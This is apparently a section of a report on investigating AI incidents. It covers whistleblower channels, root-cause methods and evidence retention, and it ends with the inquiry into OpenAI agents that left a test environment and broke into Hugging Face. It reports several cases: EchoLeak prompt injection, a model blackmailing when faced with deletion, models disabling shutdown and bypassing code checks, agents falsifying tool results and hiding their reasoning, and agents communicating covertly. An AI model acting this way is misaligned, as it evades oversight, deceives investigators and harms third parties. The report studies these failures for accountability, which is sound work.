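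Anthropic's channel started with a narrower purpose. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, such as skipping a required test, to the official in charge of it. Reports about that official could go to the board. The channel was not suited to an employee who thought the required tests measured the wrong thing.

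Some employees leave instead. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued in an essay that the company's pace was compromising safety. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A resignation attracts attention, but the company loses someone who might have raised further concerns, and engineers cannot test a broad criticism of its culture the way they could test a doubt about one assumption.

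### What a sound channel needs

Companies should record staff objections in writing, including the judgement or assumption in dispute, what might go wrong, and what evidence would change the objector's mind. Testers who can say only that something feels off should still be able to file an objection, since the GPT-4o testers could not have completed a form that required these details. With these records, a company can check how often objectors were right and reopen old cases when a rule changes.

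The reviewer should come from outside the group that made the decision or will benefit from it. This is difficult for AI because the people who understand a new model best often helped to build it. The NRC uses a panel from other parts of the organisation, with one member chosen from a list the objector proposes. That seems feasible at a company with thousands of employees, but a small company would need outside experts under a confidentiality agreement.

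The reply should give reasons and arrive by a deadline that fits the decision. A month would have been soon enough in the Tumbler Ridge case, where eight months passed between the debate and the attack, but too late for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched and withdrew within a week. The most natural deadline for answering an objection to a launch is the launch itself. Before approving it, the person responsible would sign a short answer to each open objection. This would not give every employee a veto, because the approver could disagree with an objection and explain why.

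| Channel | Written record | Who reviews | Reply | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Formal submission and case file | Panel from outside the decision; senior manager decides | Written decision with reasons | Usually to the executive director |
| NASA formal dissent | Joint paper if time allows | Next level of management | Decision goes into project records | Up to the administrator |
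| OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Report to compliance team or anonymous line | Compliance team with experts | Notice that the review has ended; no deadline | None set out; team may escalate to board committee |
| California, SB 53 | Form left to the developer | Left to the developer | Monthly updates | None; officers and directors see disclosures quarterly |

Employees who object to a decision also need a way to appeal to the board, because the chief executive may have made that decision. At OpenAI, the compliance team chooses whether a concern reaches the board's committee. A right of appeal would give that choice to the employee. Directors would have to limit appeals to serious matters to keep disputes about tone and style from taking up their meetings.

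A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could punish an objector and call the punishment performance management. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee and had nothing to do with the objection. The executive denied the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues may decide to keep quiet either way. Employees also stay silent for several reasons other than fear.

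### The law in late 2026

NRC and NASA staff have a legal protection that most employees of AI companies lack. A federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Most American whistleblower laws for private employees cover only reports that someone has broken the law, although Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's goes further. Much of what worries employees of AI companies is legal, so most of these laws would not protect them for reporting it.

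That gap prompted 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. The letter objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked companies to create anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

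California's SB 53 addresses part of the letter. Since 1 January 2026, frontier developers may not stop covered employees from making, or punish them for making, certain disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the first ground, but the second may be more useful, because an employee can show that a company broke its own published safety framework without predicting a disaster.

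The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This rule is designed for disputes over motive, like the one about the dismissed executive.

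SB 53 would have given little protection to the staff in either of this section's two main cases. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes people who test a chatbot's personality. A sycophantic update and a decision about one user also fall far short of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either.

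In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose models. People who use it can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employers have seven days to acknowledge an internal report and normally three months to respond. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive protects disclosures to the public only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the danger to the public is imminent.

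The directive protects reports of breaches rather than of dangers as such, but this limit may matter less than it does in the United States, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who believes that a company's risk assessment rests on a false assumption could therefore argue that the company is in breach.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond adequately to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law forbids what the company is doing. It would also bar companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical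 provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

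None of these laws requires a company to find out whether its employees know about its channels or trust them. A company could find out by asking staff in a short anonymous survey where they would take a safety objection, whether they have ever held one back, and what happened the last time a colleague raised one. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary will show how many employees went to the state, but not how many raised a doubt inside the company or decided not to.

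## Reconstructing what an AI system did and why

If an engineer predicts in writing before launch that nurses will not read the drafts, and a patient later takes a wrong dose, an investigator has to find out whether the nurses left the drafts unread and whether that explains the harm.

The investigator starts with the sequence of events, an ordered account of what each person and each part of the system did, with times where the records give them. For the hospital's discharge assistant, it might look like this:

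- Monday, 10:15: a doctor lowers the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg and explains the change in a note.
- Monday night: the software that copies new prescriptions to the medication list stops working.
- Wednesday, 17:40: the assistant receives the old list and the doctor's note, and drafts a sheet with the 5 mg dose.
- Wednesday, 17:44: a nurse opens the draft and approves it four seconds later.
- Wednesday, 18:10: the patient goes home. No pharmacist is on duty to check the sheet.
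- Friday: the patient, who has been taking twice the prescribed dose, faints and returns to hospital.

The sequence contains at least four contributing factors: the broken copying software, the assistant's use of the list instead of the note, the unread approval and the missing pharmacist. Recording the cause as "the model gave a wrong answer" would only repeat the 17:40 entry. It would not identify anything that could have been different, and the only change it would suggest is a better model.

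A root cause is usually a contributing factor that investigators regard as fundamental, because removing it would have prevented the incident and they see no need to look further back. Where they stop is partly their choice. The copying software may have failed because a password expired, and the failure may have gone unnoticed because the hospital had cut the job of the person who read the alerts. Asking which factor's removal would have prevented the incident doesn't identify a single root cause either, since removing any of the four would have spared this patient.

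Suppose the list is out of date at 1 in 50 discharges, the assistant then uses the old dose 1 time in 10, nurses approve half the drafts without reading them, and 1 sheet in 5 leaves without a pharmacist's check. If these conditions are independent, a wrong dose reaches a patient in 1 in 5,000 discharges (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), or about every 25 days at a hospital with 200 discharges a day. Halving any one of the four rates halves the number of wrong doses, so the hospital can start with whichever is easiest to change. If the inquiry examined only the broken software, the other three conditions would remain the next time a list was out of date. The conditions may also be linked. For example, if nurses never read the drafts on evenings without a pharmacist, the rate of wrong doses doubles.

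OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update seems to have been a failure of this kind, since several changes that each looked beneficial may have done harm only in combination.

### Factors in the agent and its surroundings

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. It sorts the factors behind an agent's failure into three kinds and links each to the data an investigator would need.

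| Kind of factor | What it covers | In the hospital case | Main data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to users and tools) | The standing instructions don't tell the assistant which source to trust when two conflict | Standing instructions, system documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
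| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The medication list was two days old | User prompts, documents the agent read, versions and errors of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The assistant did not use the doctor's note | Written reasoning, outputs and actions |

The first two kinds create the conditions for the third, which comes immediately before the incident. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does. The four subtypes are useful because they suggest different remedies. The assistant may have overlooked the note (observation), or read it without connecting it to the dose on the list (understanding). It may have registered the conflict and used the list without alerting anyone (decision-making). Or it may have settled on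 2.5 mg and then filled in the sheet from the wrong field (action). A clearer layout might help with an observation error, but a decision-making error calls for an instruction to flag conflicts.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked case. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's emails and files. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious text coming in nor the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. Ezell and colleagues could only offer two possible explanations for the cognitive error. Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's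 requests, or it identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the prompts, the model's written reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix, none of which is public. Marking untrusted text more clearly might solve the first problem but not the second, so without this evidence outsiders can't tell how much risk remains after the fix.

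### Why each person thought the system was safe

A hospital could fill in all three categories and still not know why it relied on a nurse who had thirty discharges to approve. The categories cover the agent and its immediate surroundings but have no separate place for decisions by ward managers, purchasers or regulators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, points out that aviation investigators almost always study such decisions, including those about maintenance schedules and training, as well as communication failures.

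Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method for this called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). She treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when the people and machines responsible for a safety constraint, a condition that must always hold, fail to enforce it. This can happen even when every component works as designed, for example because two departments each believe the other is checking.

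An investigator using CAST first defines the hazard and the constraint, which in the hospital case is that no patient leaves with instructions that differ from the current prescription. The investigator then maps who helps enforce the constraint, what they can do and what feedback they get, and asks what each was responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed reasonable given what they knew. Finally, the investigator looks for problems across the organisation, such as poor communication or gradual changes in working habits, and recommends improvements.

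| Level | Responsibility | Why its decisions seemed sensible | What it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Approve only correct sheets | The drafts had been right for months, and patients were waiting | The list was two days old |
| Ward manager | Give nurses time to check | Discharges were faster and nobody had reported an error | Nurses had stopped reading the drafts |
| Hospital IT department | Keep the medication list current | Staff could still see new prescriptions in the main system | The assistant relied on the copied list |
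| Software company | Design a check that works on a ward | Its records showed that a nurse had approved every draft | Many approvals took a few seconds |
| Model developer | Test how the model handles conflicting documents | The model did well in general tests | The tests contained few outdated medical lists |

As the table shows, the software company trusted its safeguard because it counted approvals, but the count did not distinguish careful approvals from those given without reading. This changes the explanation of the nurse's mistake. Retraining the nurse would not help the company detect the next lapse. CAST also reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to judge people by an outcome they couldn't foresee.

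CAST requires interviews at every level, including at companies that may not cooperate, and people may afterward give sensible reasons that they did not have at the time. If the analysis finds that everyone acted reasonably, there may be nobody responsible for making changes. CAST and the agent framework work best together because the framework helps establish what happened inside the agent on Wednesday afternoon, and CAST addresses why a mistake there could reach a patient.

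### What to keep and for how long

Investigators can apply either method only if the records survive. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processors' memory are lost first, often within a single request. The exact text that the software assembled for the model is usually lost next, unless someone logged it. Logs, document stores and an agent's saved memory last longer but can change, while model weights and training data are the most stable.

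The stable evidence often explains the most, but whoever discovers the harm usually can't get access to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the training data and attribute the behaviour to tampered examples with high confidence. The firm can use its logs to rule out some other explanations, which gives it medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs and learns that the provider has already updated the model, so it can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in its input.

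| Record | Usual holder | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and weights | Model developer | Whether a test uses the model that failed |
| Standing instructions and their change history | Software company | What the operator told the system to do that day |
| Inputs, including retrieved documents | Software company or hospital | Whether the assistant received the doctor's change |
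| Transcript and written reasoning | Software company or model developer | At which step the error appeared |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | Software company | What an agent did, and what it tried to do |
| Human approvals, with time spent | Hospital or software company | Whether anyone could have read the draft |
| Other parties' logs | Pharmacy, cloud provider, affected outsiders | Whether the system's own record is accurate |

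Records from other parties matter because an agent may be able to write to its own records. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 7% of the transcripts reviewed after the Hugging Face attack contained tool results that agents had falsified, though the falsifications the investigators saw were easy to spot. Logs kept by the system an agent acted on are better evidence than the agent's own records, and a TechRadar contributor advises companies to keep those logs where the agent can't access them.

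If the hospital uses recorded approval times to discipline nurses, they may learn to leave each draft open for a minute without reading it.

The retention period should be longer than the time it usually takes to discover an incident. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days, and a deployer with a 30-day limit would have deleted the transcript six weeks before then. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, so a full investigation may be impossible from the first day.

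The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although the postponement of the high-risk rules would delay this duty too. Six months would have covered the three slow discoveries and notifications that TechRadar lists, the longest of which took about four months. It seems a sensible default for transcripts, extended immediately once anyone reports a problem. Model versions and standing instructions take up little space and contain little personal data, so companies can keep them for years. Weights are larger but still cheap to store, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes. Keeping an old model ready to run costs much more, and companies must protect every stored copy from theft.

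Under the NIST, NSA and CISA practices of October 2026, operators should preserve model weights and test environments, as well as copies of the model saved during training, network logs and rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them, according to National Law Review. Logs should be time-stamped, hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. Operators should also check whether similar agents took part in the incident or had the same gap in their controls.

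Recovery practices can conflict with preserving evidence. Operators should shut down the affected agents, revoke any credentials they accessed, rebuild compromised environments from verified copies and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Rebuilding an environment destroys evidence unless someone copies it first, and an operator in the middle of an attack may not have time. Setting up automatic snapshots in advance avoids most of this problem. If the incident happened during training, the agencies add that recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead to new guidance on forensic evidence.

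Keeping detailed records can conflict with privacy law. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A discharge transcript contains a patient's name, diagnosis and medicines. Removing the name may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis and an admission date can identify someone. Sidhu and colleagues list privacy among the unresolved problems of monitoring for this reason. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the US practices with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident, since afterwards they may have to choose between destroying evidence and breaking a promise to users.

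The hospital already has to keep the patient's record, so the software company doesn't need to keep a second copy for years. It could instead keep the model version, the times and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a patient came to harm, the hospital could supply its copy of each file, and the hash would show whether that copy matched what the assistant received. This works only if the hospital preserves the exact version of each file, including the outdated list.

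### Testing a causal claim

With the records in hand, an investigator can repeat the event hundreds of times, which is rarely possible after a plane crash. Suppose the assistant's standing instructions include the sentence "Keep the sheet consistent with the medication list," and the investigator suspects that this sentence led the assistant to ignore the doctor's note. The investigator runs the case 200 times with the sentence and 200 times without it, using the same model version, settings and patient file, and alternates between the two so that an unannounced update would affect both. The assistant gives the old dose 12 times with the sentence and twice without it.

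The failure rates are 6% and 1%. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.1% of such experiments (by Fisher's exact test). The sentence adds an estimated five failures per 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 9.3. These results are good evidence that the sentence contributes to the error in this file.

The result is weaker evidence about the original incident. If the sentence never prevents a failure, there is about an 83% probability that Wednesday's error would not have happened without it, but the data are compatible with anything from about 26% to 96%. The sentence is neither sufficient nor necessary for the error, because the assistant got the dose right in 94% of the runs with it and wrong in two of the runs without it.

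The investigator used only one patient's file, so the experiment doesn't show how the sentence affects other patients. It may be harmless or even helpful for most of them. Deleting the sentence also shortens the instructions, so a better comparison would replace it with a neutral one of the same length. If the investigator had tried 20 different sentences and reported only the most striking result, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong by luck alone. Repeating the experiment with fresh runs for that one sentence would test whether the result was luck.

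Changing a single condition can also miss a real cause. Suppose the old dose appears both on the medication list and in a letter from the patient's previous stay. Removing either document alone might leave the failure rate unchanged, because the assistant would find the old dose in the other, and the investigator might wrongly rule out both. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns of this kind of interaction, and of edits that remove only part of the suspected cause or accidentally change something else.

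Changing one condition of an experiment has overturned some alarming interpretations. In one experiment the post describes, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The prompt had instructed the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction therefore accounted for most of the behaviour, though the 18% rate still needs explaining.

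For a long task, an investigator can restart the agent from different points in its transcript. If it fails in 5% of restarts from step 32 and in 90% of restarts from step 48, something decisive probably happened in between. Halving the interval each time would narrow a 64-step transcript to one step in about six rounds.

Comparing versions helps investigators find when a fault entered the system. If the previous release gets the same file right in 199 of 200 runs and the current one in 188, investigators can look for the cause in the change log. *Model diffing* research compares the models themselves, examining the numerical differences between a model's weights before and after further training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method that keeps only the main direction of that difference to isolate the new behaviour.

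The developer can then search the training data for examples that might have taught the model the behaviour, but has to retrain the model without them to test whether they did. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* applies both steps to a harmful behaviour that emerged while researchers were training OLMo 2, an open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The company ranked the pairs by suspected influence, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated that stage of training from the same starting point. It compared the results on 120 test prompts with those of a model retrained on the original data. This baseline is important because retraining can change a model's behaviour even when the data stay the same.

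OLMo 2 suits this work because its developers released copies of the model saved between training stages. For a frontier model, only the developer has such copies, and repeating even one stage may be expensive. Removing examples from the training data can show that they contributed to the behavior, but not why nobody noticed them before training.

### Confusion or intent

When an agent breaks a rule, the remedy depends partly on why it did so. If it deleted monitoring code to make a program faster, a filter that asks for approval before deletions may be enough. If it deleted the code to avoid oversight, it may find a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm.

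The post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite being told to allow the shutdown. They were apparently confused about which instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers made this clear. The ten cases are a selection, so they don't show that most such behaviour is innocent.

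*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a two-step procedure on six agent tasks. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the task to test each hypothesis's predictions. In one task, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a software library, but a check could block the change until someone fixed dozens or hundreds of old errors. The model bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

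If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the shortcuts became steadily rarer. If the model had instead believed that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose the narrower review more often after a shortcut, as a model that knew it had cheated might have done. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they were cautious about the second conclusion because the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

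A model's written reasoning is useful for forming such hypotheses but unreliable as proof. In another experiment, *Why did my model do that* examines why Kimi K2.5 disclosed wrongdoing at a company. Its reasoning included many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the task changed its behaviour the most, although ethics was not the motive that appeared most often. Reasoning can also partly cause behaviour. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* cites a test in which removing sentences about the model's identity from its reasoning reduced deception from 46.9% to 33%.

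Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. According to the same comment, Kimi K2 Thinking defended reading a file with a secret number as legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when asked about someone else's. Training can make this problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

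### When the evidence is incomplete

Even a perfect transcript may not allow an exact rerun. The agent may have used a website that has since changed, or sent a message that should not be sent again. Investigators can have another language model imitate the original service, but this only approximates the original situation, so they should first check that the failure still occurs in the simulation. If it doesn't, removing a suspected cause can't show whether it contributed to the failure.

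A provider may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI had done with the main model in the Hugging Face attack before outside investigators arrived. Testing a successor can show that a fault persists, but it can't rule out a fault in the old version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. This would tell investigators which version they need, though they would still have to persuade the provider to run that version.

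Investigators can also have too much to read. If 1,000 agents each produce a transcript that takes an hour to read, one person working 40 hours a week needs 25 weeks. Investigators therefore use AI models to summarise and search the records, but the records can mislead those models. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR's chief scientist described the AI analysis in the Hugging Face inquiry as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The US practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them.

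*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a more structured approach to investigating software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Several AI analysts work in parallel from a neutral record of the incident. One reconstructs the timeline, another looks for alternative explanations and a third traces the code. A separate analyst looks for evidence for and against the explanation given by the person who reported the fault, which should make it less likely that a confident first guess determines the direction of the whole investigation. However, if all the analysts run on the same model, they may all miss the same things.

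When investigators use an AI to read transcripts, they can estimate how much it misses by having people check a sample. The sample would have to include the kinds of deception investigators most want to catch. A provider can use the same method to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

### METR's questions

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder reports the questions that METR wants such an investigation to answer. The first group concerns what happened:

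- Which models took part, and under what conditions?
- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it take active steps to deceive people?
- Did different copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something more severe in other circumstances?

The second group concerns why:

- Can investigators trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it?
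- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the root causes?

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data.

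METR uses "root cause" mainly for the origin of a model's behaviour in its training. That fits its concern with what agents might do next, but it leaves out much of what CAST covers. For example, Anthropic's test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a partner. An investigator could trace the models' behaviour to a particular training run without learning why neither company noticed the open connection. To find that out, the investigator could ask staff what each team believed the other had checked.

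METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower initial inquiries that would give the public and affected parties the basic facts sooner. These inquiries could start with the sequence of events, the model versions and the active safeguards, since investigators can establish most of these from records without retraining a model.

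## Who should investigate, and the Hugging Face case

METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it to. OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could cover, supplied their evidence and could delete non-public information from their report. Whether that counts as an independent inquiry depends on what "independent" means, because an inquiry can be independent in some ways but not others.

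### Five parts of independence

An investigation's independence depends on who:

- pays for it
- sets its scope, meaning the events, dates and questions it covers
- controls access to records, systems and staff
- may cut or change the text of the report
- decides whether and when to publish

Suppose the hospital pays a university team to find out why its patient received the wrong dose, and the contract gives the team control over what it writes and publishes. If the software company refuses to hand over the transcript, the team can't establish whether the assistant received the doctor's note. A team with the transcript but no right to publish could answer that question for this hospital, but couldn't share the answer with other hospitals that use the same assistant.

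Payment may matter less than access, although it attracts the most suspicion. A paid investigator who can demand any record and publish without permission is in a stronger position than an unpaid one who sees only what the company selects. Payment does the most damage when the investigator hopes for more work from the same client, but an unpaid investigator who hopes to be invited back has much the same reason to be tactful.

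Investigators also need some independence from government. An agency that wrote a rule or approved a product has a reason to avoid finding that its decision contributed to an accident.

### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has legal backing for all five parts. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose it as the model for a federal AI investigator, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

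Congress funds the board. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Since 1975 the board has been separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions.

The National Transportation Safety Board must investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, whether or not the airline agrees. Its investigators can enter the accident site, copy records, test wreckage and subpoena documents or testimony. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and their records.

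The NTSB doesn't employ enough specialists to understand every aircraft, so an organization whose people or products were involved in an accident can become a "party" to the investigation if it can supply useful technical experts. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Their experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, and help to establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. The parties may propose findings, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

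A manufacturer knows more than anyone about its aircraft and may have the most to lose from the findings. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the party system for the board around 2000, warned about this conflict of interest. The board can punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown off an airliner in flight.

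NTSB investigations do not determine blame or legal liability. The board may find that a pilot let the aircraft fly too slowly, but it cannot fine the pilot or suspend their licence. It can only make recommendations, which the recipients may reject. Federal law also bars the board's reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages arising from the accident. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports and ask a court for the underlying documents, so the rule protects only the board's conclusions. This makes it less risky for an airline's engineers to help the board reach those conclusions.

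Major investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board usually take one to two years, although the board normally publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about a month. Its independence from the White House is less secure than its independence from airlines. In May 2025 President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

### The warnings before the breach

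In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent communicating in a way nobody had planned, and cases of forbidden internet access |
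| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; responders find that an internal system is compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without naming a culprit |
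| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Staff noticed the problem three times before the breach, but each time the company did not recognise how serious it was. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Responders to the outage in early July found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. They had blocked the routes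 they knew about when the tests resumed.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A fair judgement also depends on how many similar alerts staff correctly closed during those weeks. If they had handled hundreds of harmless ones, a mistake on 27 June would be easier to understand. OpenAI's report doesn't give that number or explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue.

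OpenAI did not detect the breach for about a week. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. After comparing evidence, the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. The breach was attributed a day later and publicly disclosed the day after that.

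OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Testing this claim would be useful, but the outside inquiry did not cover it.

### How the outside inquiry worked

OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators on 29 July. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract with METR alongside two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit the investigators valued at about $400,000.

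The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed about what happens in an incident, and OpenAI added a seventh about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the episode was part of a broader pattern, and it left out METR's questions about more severe behaviour and causes in training.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. It chose the first date because, by its account, a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, and the last because it saw no meaningful attack on Hugging Face afterwards. Those dates are sensible for a history of one break-in, but they exclude the warning in late May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure,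 which continued after 13 July. The alert of 27 June and the July outage fell within the dates, but the inquiry's questions did not cover whether OpenAI responded to them adequately.

#### Access to evidence

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others before the first visit ended. During the second visit, they tested how complete the collection was by randomly sampling the agents' messages and checking whether it included the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. For 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found the writer's transcript in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the collection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

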